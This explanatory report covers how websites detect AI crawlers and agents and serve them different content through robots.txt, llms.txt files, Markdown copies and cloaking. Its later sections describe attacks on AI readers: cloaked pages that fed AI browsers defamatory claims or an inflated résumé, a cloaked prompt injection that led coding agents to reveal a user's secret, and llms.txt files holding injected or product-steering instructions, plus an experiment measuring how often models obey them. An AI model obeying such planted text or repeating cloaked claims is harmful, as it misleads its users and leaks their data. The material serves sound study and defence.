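# How websites reshape content for AI readers, and what that changes in what models see and learn

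## How models and agents read the web

Companies train large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text from billions of web pages. Later, when someone asks a question, software may fetch more pages and add their text to the model's input. For most of the web's history, site owners wrote for people and tolerated crawlers, the programs that visit pages automatically. Many owners now treat AI systems as a separate audience. They publish simplified copies of pages for AI systems, block them by name, sell advertisements that only AI systems receive, or write pages to try to influence their answers. These practices might give people new ways to manipulate AI systems, feed the output of models into later models, or change the quality of training data. The extent of these effects depends a good deal on how a page gets from a server to a model.

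Automated programs make more than half of the requests for web pages on the network of Cloudflare, a content delivery network (CDN), which is a company that answers requests on behalf of websites and can apply rules to their visitors. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives Cloudflare's figure for June 2026 as 57.5%, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), from the end of September, still puts the share above half. The share depends heavily on which requests are counted. The headline measure on Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* covers only requests for HTML, the code of the page itself. For all web requests, TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), also using Cloudflare's data, gives a bot share of 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The gap probably exists because a person's browser requests dozens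 of images, fonts and scripts after receiving a page, while a crawler collecting only text stops at the first file. Both totals include ordinary search engines, price scrapers and attackers' tools as well as AI.

AI companies use three kinds of program to read the web. Training crawlers collect pages to train models. Examples are OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and CCBot, which is run by the non-profit Common Crawl, whose archive many developers use. Search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot, collect pages for a search index. User-triggered fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, open a page when it is needed to answer a person's question. Google is the large exception. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear complain in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that it uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a site can hardly stay in Google's results while keeping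 out of its AI products. They write for Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling crawlers, but mixed-purpose crawlers do account for much of the traffic. According to TechnologyChecker's reading of Cloudflare's data, they made 39% of AI crawling requests in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 48% for training, 8% for search and 4% for users' requests. These shares are uncertain because Cloudflare relabelled its records during the year, which alone moved the training share for August from 40% to 48%.

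### From a page to a training corpus

Suppose a small museum has a page with its history, opening hours and ticket prices. A training crawler works from a long list of addresses. It requests the museum's page, stores the HTML the server returns and adds any new links to its list.

The raw file is of little use for training, because most of the code of a modern page is layout, menus, scripts and cookie notices. An extraction program tries to keep only the main text. It often uses rules of thumb, such as that long paragraphs with few links are probably content and short lines full of links are probably a menu. It sometimes removes useful content, such as a table of opening hours, or keeps a cookie notice.

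Extraction also determines whether a model receives text that human visitors don't see. HTML can contain comments, descriptions of images, and passages that the page's style rules make invisible. A browser applies those rules and doesn't display the hidden passages, but a simple extractor that ignores the rules may well keep them. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compares what sites serve to browsers and to AI visitors. Its measuring tool collects text with zero opacity, zero font size or an off-screen position separately from visible text, along with comments, image descriptions and invisible Unicode characters.

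Filters then remove much of what the crawler collected. They typically drop pages that are in the wrong language, have very few words or repeat the same lines. Other filters use a small model to score each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. None of these filters checks whether a page's facts, such as a museum's opening hours, are correct. They judge the form of a text, so a fluent but false page can pass while a true but fragmentary one is removed.

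Deduplication removes copies. Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, a common method cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the two resulting sets, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of five-word runs that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. If fifty travel sites copy the museum's description word for word, J is close to 1 for every pair, and the developers keep one copy. If each site rewrites the description in its own words, the versions share few runs, J is close to 0, and all fifty may be kept. Someone who wants a claim to appear many times in the data therefore has a reason to vary the wording.

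The remaining text enters the training corpus, the body of text from which the model learns. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in the corpus. The museum's page is a tiny part of the corpus, and its effect on the finished model is usually impossible to trace. Months may pass before the company releases a model trained on the page, and if the museum later corrects an error there, that model does not change.

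### From a page to an answer

The other, much quicker route runs through an answer engine, an AI system that searches the web and writes an answer with sources. A search crawler may have indexed the museum's page weeks before anyone asks about it, or a user-triggered fetcher may open the page seconds after the question.

The system still has to extract the text from the HTML, which can introduce the same errors. It then usually splits the text into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a whole page is often too long and mostly irrelevant. In many systems, another program converts the question and each chunk into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the chunks by how close their numbers are to the question's. The ranking may also depend on keyword matches and the site's reputation. The system adds the few top-ranked chunks to the model's context, the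 text available to the model as it writes.

Splitting a page into chunks can change what a passage appears to mean. If the heading "Winter hours" falls into one chunk and "closed on Mondays" into the next, the model may report that the museum closes on Mondays all year. Writers who know about chunking can guard against this by making each paragraph make sense on its own. Others can use the same knowledge just to make a paragraph rank higher.

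The two routes give a single page very different weight. The museum's page is one among billions in a training corpus, but it may be one of only five or ten passages the model reads to answer a question, and perhaps the only one if the question is about that museum. When answering, the model reads the page in the same context as the user's question and the company's instructions, and it has no wholly reliable way to tell instructions from material it is only meant to read. Altering one page can change an answer the same day, but only for people whose questions lead to that page.

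Both routes can miss part of the page before any of these steps begins. Suppose the museum's ticket prices are not in the HTML, and a JavaScript script loads them once the page is open in a browser. Chen and colleagues mention in passing that the major AI vendors' crawlers do not run JavaScript. This is probably because a crawler would need a full browser engine for every page, which takes more memory and computing and has to wait for further files, and it would have to do this billions of times. So the crawler gets the history and the opening hours but no prices, and on a site that loads all its text by script, it gets an almost empty page. Some owners respond by having their server assemble the finished page in advance for crawlers, which is harmless if the text is the same. Agents that operate a browser run the scripts and see the prices.

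### How a site recognises a visitor

A site must identify AI visitors before it can treat them differently. Chen and colleagues sort the available signals into four classes: the name a visitor declares, its network address, the technical fingerprint of its software, and its behaviour over time.

A visitor's declared name is in the User-Agent, a line in each web request. A fetcher from OpenAI uses "ChatGPT-User", and a browser gives its name and version. The sender can put any text in this line, so it identifies a visitor only when the declared name is true.

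The network address is harder to fake. Several AI companies publish the address ranges their crawlers use, so a site can check whether a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot comes from one of Anthropic's addresses. But many operators rent their machines from cloud companies, whose addresses pass from one customer to another. An operator that wants its own addresses has to pay a lot for them and inherits their existing reputation.

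Fingerprinting identifies a visitor's software by how it behaves. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. Chrome's list differs in contents and order from that of, for example, a simple download script, so a visitor that claims to be Chrome but opens the connection like a script is probably not Chrome. The site can also send some JavaScript and check whether it runs, or track behaviour over time, since a visitor that opens four hundred pages in a minute is probably automated. CDNs combine these signals to make automatic decisions for thousands of sites. Chen and colleagues found that about one in five popular sites refuses a visitor just for declaring itself to be an AI agent.

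A newer method, Web Bot Auth, lets sites verify an agent's identity cryptographically instead of guessing it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. An agent's operator creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of each request, including the site's name and the address of the published key, and attaches the signature with an expiry time. The site, or its CDN, fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can copy the name "ChatGPT-User" but cannot produce the signature without the private key.

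A valid signature shows that somebody who holds a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission to be there. A signature that covers only the site's name is valid for any page on that site until it expires, so an eavesdropper who captured one could reuse it. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures last at most 24 hours. The scheme is also voluntary, so it helps honest agents gain recognition but does not stop others from posing as ordinary browsers.

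Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the general format for signed requests dates from February 2024 and that Cloudflare proposed using it for bots in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the protocol as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026. Use is growing but still limited. The article also quotes a researcher at DataDome, which sells bot detection, who noticed that Meta had begun to sign some requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and who described the volume only as "relatively small".

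That observation comes from a LinkedIn post with no counts or percentages. The researcher says sites still need fingerprinting to recognise Meta's other agents.

### What robots.txt can do

Signals of this kind let a site enforce a decision. The older way is to state the decision and rely on visitors to respect it. A site does this in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed place on the site that tells named crawlers which pages they may fetch. The convention is about three decades old and became a formal internet standard in 2022. If the museum wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but keep its pages out of OpenAI's training data, it can write:

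```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for every page on the site. OpenAI treats the two settings as independent, but says it may use one crawl for both purposes if a site allows both crawlers.

A robots.txt file can't enforce its own rules. A crawler downloads it, and the crawler's operator has decided beforehand whether the program will comply. Anthropic promises that its bots honour robots.txt. OpenAI used to describe ChatGPT-User as covered by such rules too, but it dropped that wording in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. There is a case for the change, since a fetcher acting on a person's request somewhat resembles a browser, and browsers have never checked robots.txt. The museum's owner may reply that a browser shows the page to a visitor, while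 the fetcher often makes the visit unnecessary.

The rule has limits even when a crawler obeys it. It applies to one host, so a shop on a separate subdomain needs its own file. It does not cover copies of the museum's text on other sites, or copies that a crawler took before the rule existed. It also governs only fetching, though newer opt-out signals try to address what a company does with a page afterwards. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* advises owners to keep logins on pages that must stay private, because the file is "not a security boundary".

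### Cloaking and its missing witness

A site that can tell its visitors apart can give them different pages. Cloaking means serving materially different content at the same address depending on who requests it. Giving phones a narrower layout or showing visitors in France prices in euros is not cloaking.

Cloaking grew up around search engines. A search engine ranks a page by the copy its crawler collected, so a scammer could get a high ranking by showing the crawler a respectable article, then send people who clicked on the result to a shop selling counterfeit watches. Because this made rankings unreliable, search engines came to treat cloaking as spam and may demote or remove sites that do it.

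Cloaking software was still sold after the ban. In *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues bought or otherwise obtained ten cloaking programs from underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188. The programs recognised crawlers mainly by User-Agent and network address, much the same signals that sites now use to recognise AI agents. One supplier sold a list of about 54,000 crawler addresses, updated twice a day, for $350 a year. For search terms that attract fraud, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements, 11.7% of the top hundred results and 4.9% of the advertisements cloaked against Google's crawler. Those terms were chosen to find cloaking, so the figures do not describe the web at large. An earlier study cited in the paper found cloaked results in only 2.2% of searches for trending keywords.

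But search cloaking had a weakness, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the person who clicked through saw the page. Someone who expected an article and landed on a watch shop's page knew that something was wrong and could complain, and a researcher could repeat the visit. The user of an AI agent sees only the agent's answer, not the page it read. If the museum's site gave agents a paragraph calling the museum the finest in the country and left that paragraph out for browsers, the user would see the praise but not where it came from. If the user followed the link, their browser would get the ordinary page without the paragraph, and they would naturally conclude that the model had made the claim up.

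## llms.txt files and Markdown copies of pages

Site owners can also write for AI systems openly, in files that any visitor can request. The best-known format is llms.txt, a short guide that helps language models navigate a site. It is written in Markdown, which is plain text with light formatting marks. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research groups fast.ai and Answer.AI, proposed the format in September 2024 and revised it in August 2026.

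Howard (2024) argues in *The /llms.txt file, v2* that web pages suit people better than models, partly because extracting the useful text from HTML is error-prone. Most sites are also too long to fit in a model's context. Models read text in short pieces called tokens, and AI companies usually charge by the token, so unnecessary tokens add time and expense. Howard proposes that each site publish a guide at a predictable address, with links to a Markdown copy of each useful page.

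The small museum's file might look like this:

```
# Harbour Museum

> A museum of fishing and boatbuilding, open all year.

Winter hours apply from November to March.

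## Visiting

- [Opening hours](/visit/hours.md): Summer and winter hours
- [Tickets](/visit/tickets.md): Prices and group bookings

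## Optional

- [The building](/about/building.md): History of the old sail loft
```

The top line names the site and is the only required part. The line after the > mark is a summary. Below it, the owner can add free text to help a model interpret the rest, such as the dates of the winter hours. Each ## heading opens a list of links, and the note after a colon describes the linked page, so an agent can choose which pages to open. By convention, an agent short of space can skip the links under "Optional". The addresses end in .md because they lead to Markdown copies. If the museum puts its ticket prices in tickets.md, a crawler that does not run JavaScript can then read them.

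Despite its similar name, llms.txt doesn't grant or block access the way robots.txt does. Unlike a sitemap, which lists all of a site's pages for search engines, it contains only what the site's owner selects. Howard expected agents to use it while helping someone with a question, but training crawlers can collect it too.

Under the original proposal, an agent had to guess whether a site had an llms.txt file. Users most often asked for a way to find the files, according to *Changes* (2026), the project's account of the revision. A page can now link to the llms.txt that covers it and to its own Markdown copy. Under the revision, a file covers the pages under its own path, so one in a site's /docs/ directory describes only the documentation. People who control a single directory on a shared host can therefore publish their own. The original version came with a tool that loaded all the linked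 pages into a model's context at once. Howard has dropped the tool and now expects agents to read the llms.txt and fetch only the pages they need.

### What the published files contain

Most of these files reflect little judgement by the site owner. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examines the text of 584,107 of them. To collect them, Common Crawl drew a random sample of hosts that its crawler had recently fetched successfully and requested /llms.txt from each, about 5.2 million addresses in all. From a smaller sample, it also requested llms-full.txt, a longer companion file meant to hold a site's full text. It also added hosts that it already knew published either file.

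Nearly 70% of the requests ended in a "not found" error. More than half a million other servers reported success but sent an HTML page instead, which some sites do for any address they don't recognise, and 136,578 sent their robots.txt. 11.72% of the sampled addresses returned a text file for /llms.txt itself.

Software produced at least 68% of the files from templates. Some programs sign their output. To find the rest of the templated files, Common Crawl removed the names, links and numbers from each file and looked for identical remainders. Wix, a website builder and host, accounts for 41% of all the files, so its default setting largely determines what a typical llms.txt contains. Wix also inserts a line inviting agents to call its software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to use outside programs. This is largely why 45% of all files mention MCP.

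Chatbots wrote some of the remaining files. About 1.4% of the files show traces of one, most often an unfilled placeholder for a company's name, and 287 contain the citation marks that ChatGPT leaves when someone copies its answer. The true share is surely higher, since careful owners delete such traces. Models that read these files are using another model's output as a guide to the site, which creates a small feedback loop.

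About half of the files (49.9%) have the full structure that Howard specified: a title, a summary and sections of links. But this structure is a poor sign of usefulness. Nearly a quarter of the files contain no links, and the explanatory notes appear only about a third of the time. Files generated by All in One SEO, a WordPress plugin, have a median of 138 links and never a summary, much like a sitemap. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, fills the files on unused domains with a 148-token sales pitch that always includes a title and a summary but no links.

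Some site owners mistakenly think llms.txt can control crawlers. Common Crawl found policy language in 6.59% of the files, including limits on how fast crawlers may visit, copyright notices and demands for citation. This language has no effect, because the format does not provide for rules and no crawler has to read the file. In 32 files, the owner listed Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, as unwelcome. Common Crawl was able to check 31 of those sites' robots.txt files, which CCBot does obey. None blocked CCBot from the whole site, although eleven blocked it from a few paths. Owners who relied on llms.txt to keep their sites out of training data have probably had them collected anyway.

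Ten files matched Common Crawl's patterns for severe prompt injection, which is text that an AI reader may take as an instruction instead of content. Staff read all ten and judged six to be false alarms, some of which quoted chat models' control markers to explain them. The four genuine cases were a security researcher's labelled trap, a request that the reader become a catgirl, a joke about poisoning crawler logs, and an order to bark like a dog and fetch a second file. None looks like serious crime, although a real attacker could also instruct an AI reader to fetch another file.

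Commercial steering is more common. In 102 files, site owners told models to do things like always recommend their product or never mention competitors. Milder requests, such as focusing on certain pages, appeared in 3,793 files. Common Crawl searched for fixed phrases, so it will have missed instructions in less obvious wording.

### Who requests the files

An llms.txt file can only influence systems that read it. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined traffic to 137,210 domains that use analytics from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools. About 38,000 of them published a valid llms.txt file. In May 2026, 97% of those files received no requests from people or programs.

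The remaining 3% received about 22,000 requests over the month, roughly twenty per file. Tools that audit sites for search marketing made 21.7% of them, and Ahrefs' own crawlers made almost half of that share. Another 12% came from programs that study or score llms.txt files. AI systems made 19.5%, mostly agents and the services that support them (10.5%) and training crawlers (5.3%). Crawlers for AI search made only 233 requests. An owner who publishes the file to appear in AI answers will therefore usually gain nothing directly.

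Coding agents are the main exception. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requested the files more often than any AI search crawler or assistant. This fits Howard's account that agents use llms.txt most heavily to navigate software documentation. According to specification.website's */llms.txt*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish the file for their own developer documentation, although no model vendor discloses whether its crawlers read other sites' files.

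Linehan also checked requests for llms.txt files that did not exist. None came from AI bots, so the bots apparently follow a link or an instruction rather than guess the address. The links that Howard introduced in August, after Linehan's measurements, may therefore lead more bots to the files. The files' true influence may differ from the request counts, because the study looked for files at the root of each domain, which may miss those that cover only a documentation directory, and because a request does not show that a model used the text.

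### Why the adoption figures disagree

Published estimates of the share of sites with an llms.txt file range from almost zero to more than a quarter. Common Crawl's researchers give their own results and quote figures from Sistrix, a search-marketing company, and the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web. PPC Land (2026) reports a count by Originality.ai, which sells content-checking software, and a survey of large companies by ProGEO.ai.

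| Study | Sites counted | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Sistrix | All websites | under 0.005% |
| Originality.ai | More than 3 million monitored sites, May 2026 | at most 1.2% |
| Web Almanac | Its survey for 2025 | about 2% |
| ProGEO.ai | Fortune 500 companies, March 2026 | 7.4% |
| Common Crawl | Hosts its crawler had recently fetched, July 2026 | 11.72% |
| Chen and colleagues | 6,648 popular domains, October 2026 | 17% |
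| Linehan | 137,210 domains using Ahrefs' analytics, May 2026 | 28% |

The estimates probably differ mostly because they cover different sites. A count of all websites includes millions of abandoned ones, while Ahrefs' customers care about search rankings and hear about new files that might improve them. Linehan calls 28% an upper bound for that reason. Timing also matters, since Originality.ai's count rose from 4,088 files in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026.

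The measured adoption rate also depends on what counts as an llms.txt file. In Common Crawl's sample, 22.32% of the /llms.txt addresses returned a success code, but only about half of those returned text. Counting every successful response, rather than only those with text, would nearly double the rate.

### An experiment on published instructions

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a model does receive the file. On about 70 of the popular sites they surveyed, owners used llms.txt to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over other sources, or which of its products to recommend. The researchers selected 66 of these directives and had a language model write questions for each one that an ordinary user might ask and whose answers the directive would change. The model also described what an answer following the directive would look like. This produced 118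 questions about 59 sites.

Six openly available models then answered the questions. Each received the text of the site's homepage and the relevant part of its llms.txt, once with the directive and once without it. The language model that had written the questions judged whether each answer followed the directive. It was not told which version the answering model had received.

The answers matched the directive 56.9% of the time when it was present and 50.0% of the time when it was removed. The homepage probably promotes the same products in the same flattering terms, so a model can give the owner's preferred answer without any instruction. The 6.9-percentage-point difference is therefore a better measure of the directive's effect than the 56.9% figure. Its 95% confidence interval is 3.2 to 11.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Individual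 models gave between five and thirteen more matching answers out of 118 when the directive was present.

In a repeat of the test, a system prompt that marked the retrieved text as untrusted reduced the share of matching answers to 46.8% without the directive and 53.5% with it. The models apparently relied a little less on everything the site said about itself, but the directive still added 6.7 points. One reason may be that a sentence such as "describe us as the leading supplier" contains both an instruction and a claim about the company, so a model that doesn't follow the instruction may still repeat the claim.

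The test conditions favoured the directives. The questions were ones on which a directive should matter, and Chen and colleagues placed the file in the model's context themselves, whereas an answer engine would first have to fetch it. If a system read the file before one relevant answer in a hundred, the 6.9-point effect would average about 0.07 points across all relevant answers. Nobody has measured how often systems actually read it. Linehan's 97% is a share of files, so it can't directly replace the one-in-a-hundred figure, but the 233 requests from AI search crawlers suggest that systems very rarely read the file for ordinary questions.

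The risk is higher for coding agents, which do read these files. A software company could use its llms.txt to recommend its own paid service for a task that a free library does equally well, and a programmer might accept the suggestion without opening the documentation. The file is public, though, so a rival or researcher can find the recommendation.

### Markdown copies and what they save

Howard's other proposal, a Markdown copy of each page, does not depend on llms.txt. A site can publish the copy at a separate address or serve it at the page's ordinary address through content negotiation, in which the visitor's software lists its preferred formats in the request's Accept header. Browsers ask for text/html, but an agent can ask for text/markdown, and a server that has a Markdown version returns it. A server without one normally sends the usual HTML.

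Cloudflare introduced a service called Markdown for Agents on 12 February 2026. Once a site's owner turns it on, Cloudflare answers requests for Markdown by fetching the HTML from the site's server and converting it. It also sends an estimated token count, which helps an agent decide whether to split the page into chunks. Since the conversion starts from the HTML, it probably can't include text that a script would load later, such as the museum's prices.

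At launch, every converted page also carried a signal that it could be used for AI training, search and answers. Cloudflare said owners would later be able to set their own policy. Until then, an owner who only wanted agents to process pages more efficiently also declared those pages open to training.

Cloudflare's announcement takes 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown, a reduction of about 80%, mostly because the Markdown version leaves out menus, scripts and layout code. Changing the format alone saves much less, at least for tables. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), a study of questions about documents with many tables, found that Markdown tables used 8–17% fewer tokens than the same tables in HTML, with similar accuracy. An AI company whose extraction program already removes menus and scripts has little to gain from Cloudflare's Markdown version beyond no longer having to do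 that work itself.

Markdown seems to preserve most of what a model needs. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes an agent that checks web pages for phishing. The agent performed almost equally well with raw HTML and Markdown, but slightly worse with plain text, probably because plain text lacks headings and links.

An agent that has to operate a page may need more detail. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared full HTML with the accessibility tree, a compact outline of a page's buttons, links and text that browsers build for screen readers. Models that spent more tokens on reasoning before acting made better use of the full HTML. A format that saves tokens for a weak model may therefore leave out information that a stronger one could use.

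### Interfaces built for agents

Some sites go further and let agents query their data directly, as Wix does with its MCP line. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared several such arrangements using four simulated online shops with 4,421 real product offers. Agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were given 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest suitable graphics card or completing a purchase. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

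The HTML agent browsed the shops by clicking links and filling in forms, and read each page as an accessibility tree. The retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) agent searched an index of text that the researchers had already extracted from the shops' pages. The MCP agent called search and purchase functions that differed from shop to shop. The NLWeb agent sent each shop questions in ordinary language and received product data in a shared format.

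The main score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the agent's results that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct results that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the shops have sixteen correct offers and an agent returns ten offers, eight of them correct, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. The averages over all tasks and models were as follows.

| Interface | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
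|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

Steiner and colleagues did not test Markdown copies, though people sometimes cite such results in favour of special pages for agents. Much of the HTML agent's cost came from browsing. It needed 23 steps per task on average, while the others could search directly. The RAG agent had the highest F1 and used the fewest tokens, and it searched text from the shops' ordinary pages. The shops did not have to publish anything new for these searches, although the researchers gave the agent special functions for filling the basket and paying.

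The advantage also depended on the task. On vague requests, such as one for a keyboard suitable for remote work, the HTML agent scored 0.63, slightly ahead of RAG at 0.61 and MCP at 0.59. Browsing may help when the user hasn't said exactly what to look for.

### Mueller's objections

John Mueller, who advises site owners on behalf of Google Search, is the best-known critic of Markdown copies. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Mueller Calls Markdown-For-Bots Idea ‘A Stupid Idea’* reports his response to a developer who planned to send Markdown to any visitor identifying as GPTBot or ClaudeBot. Mueller doubted that a crawler expecting HTML would treat a Markdown file as anything more than plain text, or follow its links. He also asked what would happen to the site's menus and internal links, which crawlers use to discover pages. These are good objections to the developer's plan, but they are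 weaker against content negotiation, where only software that requests Markdown receives it.

Mueller also checked his own test sites for demand for Markdown. The only crawlers there that listed Markdown as an accepted format were search-marketing tools, he said in a discussion covered by Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Mueller Shares Their Experience With Markdown For AI SEO*. He also said his servers don't record the Accept header by default, so many site owners could not tell whether anyone had asked for Markdown. *Google's Mueller Says AI Crawlers Access Sitemaps & RSS In His Logs* (Southern, October 2026) reported that AI crawlers do fetch two older kinds of machine-readable file from Mueller's sites, sitemaps and RSS feeds, which list new posts.

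Cloudflare, by contrast, says that popular coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenCode, already request Markdown. Both accounts can be true, because coding agents mostly visit documentation and would probably not visit Mueller's test sites. Linehan quotes Mueller calling llms.txt a "temporary crutch" that may save tokens for coding tools. Google's developer site also offers Markdown copies of its help documents, though Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google does not provide them for Search.

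The saving per page is small. At the $1.25 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5 in Steiner and colleagues' tests, the 13,030 tokens saved on Cloudflare's announcement would have cost about 1.6 cents. The saving matters for an agent that reads hundreds of pages for one task, and much less for a company that extracts a page's text once and stores it.

There is no good evidence that llms.txt files or Markdown copies bring a site more attention in AI answers. The marketing company SE Ranking compared 300,000 domains and found no connection between having an llms.txt file and how often language models cite the site, according to Search Engine Journal. Mueller argues that such a file can't help a model choose between sites, because every owner can praise their own. Search engines had the same problem with the keywords tag, a hidden line describing the page, which many owners filled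 with misleading terms.

A separate copy for machines can also come to differ from the page that people see. An owner who maintains both by hand may update the museum's prices in one and forget the other, or deliberately add something to the Markdown. Cloudflare's automatic conversion largely avoids this because it makes the Markdown from the current HTML each time.

Chen and colleagues looked for such differences by visiting popular sites with software that resembled Chrome but asked for Markdown. They compared only the main text of the two versions, so that a change of format would not count. The text still differed on 6.2% of sites, compared with 0.9% when they fetched the ordinary page again. On 19 sites the Markdown version addressed AI systems, mostly to point them to llms.txt or explain that the copy was for them. Three sites tried to influence what AI systems said or believed. Two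 of these were software sites that told models to trust the page over what they had learned in training, which is sensible if the documentation has changed. The third was a company that told assistants how to describe it and which categories not to put it in.

Publishers can also put advertisements in Markdown pages, as TIME has done for AI agents. Content negotiation makes such additions easy to check, since anyone can send the same Accept header and compare the two versions. A site that chooses which version to send based on the visitor's name or network address is harder to inspect.

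## What popular sites serve to visitors that say they are AI

SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two demonstrations of how easily a page can be cloaked against AI systems. In one, SPLX, which sells security testing for AI, built a portfolio site for an invented designer called Zerphina Quortane. The site sent browsers an ordinary biography, but visitors whose User-Agent named an AI system got a page that called her a saboteur and described made-up project failures and ethical violations. Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, and other AI tools repeated the accusations. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity warned that anything was wrong.

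For the second test, SPLX put the résumés of five invented job candidates online and had Atlas score them. The server gave AI visitors an inflated version of one résumé, Natalie Carter's, with grander job titles and added claims of leadership. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the same model read downloaded copies of the résumés shown to human visitors, it scored her 26 and ranked her last. The other four candidates got identical scores both times, so the switch from web pages to files probably didn't affect the scores.

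Carter's page contained a dishonest résumé but no hidden instructions. A candidate could publish the same résumé openly, but with cloaking, a recruiter who checks the page finds nothing false. The biography would be harder to use against a real person. Few people defame themselves on their own sites, so an attacker would have to write a separate page about the victim and get the answer engine to select it.

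In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) proposed combining cloaking with prompt injection so that only agents would receive the malicious instruction. Zychlinski built an internal test site containing programming documentation. When the server recognised an agent, it prompted the agent to identify itself with a secret stored on the user's machine, then supplied the documentation so that the user would notice nothing. The attack worked on the programming tool Cursor with all three models tested, though newer models have since replaced them.

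These tests show that the method works, but not that anyone else uses it, since SPLX and Zychlinski built the sites themselves and sent the agents there. Zychlinski called for crawlers that would look for such pages across the web.

### How to tell cloaking from ordinary change

Chen and colleagues ran a search of this kind in October 2026. Their main program opened connections exactly as Chrome does but, like the major AI crawlers, did not run JavaScript. It requested each page under Chrome's name and then under fourteen others, including ChatGPT-User, GPTBot and Googlebot. Only this name, the User-Agent, changed between requests, so only the name could explain any difference in how a site responded.

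Some pages change between visits, so simply comparing a browser's copy with an AI visitor's copy would be misleading. A small museum's homepage, for example, might feature a random exhibit each time it loads. When Chen and colleagues counted every difference in the main text, a repeat visit by Chrome differed from the first on 7.2% of sites, and visits under AI names differed on 7.7–8.9%. Most of the apparent cloaking was therefore pages changing by themselves.

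To measure this ordinary change, they fetched each page as Chrome three times: before the other visits, after them, and at a random point in between. They defined the distance d between two texts as one minus the Jaccard similarity of their five-word runs, the same measure that developers use to find near copies in training data. If C₁ and C₂ are the first and last Chrome copies and A is the copy sent to an AI name, the unexplained difference is:

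Δ = min(d(C₁, A), d(C₂, A)) − d(C₁, C₂)

The formula uses the smaller of the two distances in case the page changed partway through the visits. Suppose the museum's two Chrome copies are 0.10 apart because of the random exhibit. If the AI copy is 0.12 from the nearer one, Δ is 0.02, below the 0.05 threshold. If the AI copy also lacks the ticket prices and is 0.40 away, Δ is 0.30 and the page counts as altered.

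This measure misses short additions. Twelve extra words praising the museum would change the distance for a 2,000-word page by only about 0.01. A second measure therefore counts the text in sentences that appear only in the AI copy and subtracts the amount that normally changes between Chrome visits. Chen and colleagues tested both measures on pages where they had planted changes. The first alone found 25% of the changes, and the two together found 97%.

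The third Chrome copy tests for false alarms, because a site has no reason to treat it differently from the other two. The researchers used half of the sites to set thresholds that would flag this copy as altered on no more than 1% of sites. When they applied those thresholds to the other half, the overall false-alarm rate was 0.9%.

Refusals were easier to identify. Chen and colleagues counted a refusal when all three Chrome visits succeeded but another visitor got an error, a block page, a challenge meant to stop bots, or no reply within 25 seconds.

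### What the sites sent

The researchers started from the 10,000 most popular domains on Tranco, a ranking made for research. They dropped domains that gave Chrome no usable page and merged national versions of the same site, which left 4,705 sites. They tested the homepage and up to two other pages on each. These are some of the results from their university's network.

| Declared name | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
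|---|---|---|
| Chrome, third visit | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| CCBot | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Refusal was much more common than alteration. Sites refused the AI names 17.7% to 27.8% of the time but the unknown bot only 5.7% of the time, so most refusals depended on the site or its CDN recognising the name. Sites also refused names that do not belong to AI systems, turning away the false Googlebot about as often as ChatGPT-User, and python-requests, the default name of a common download tool, slightly more often.

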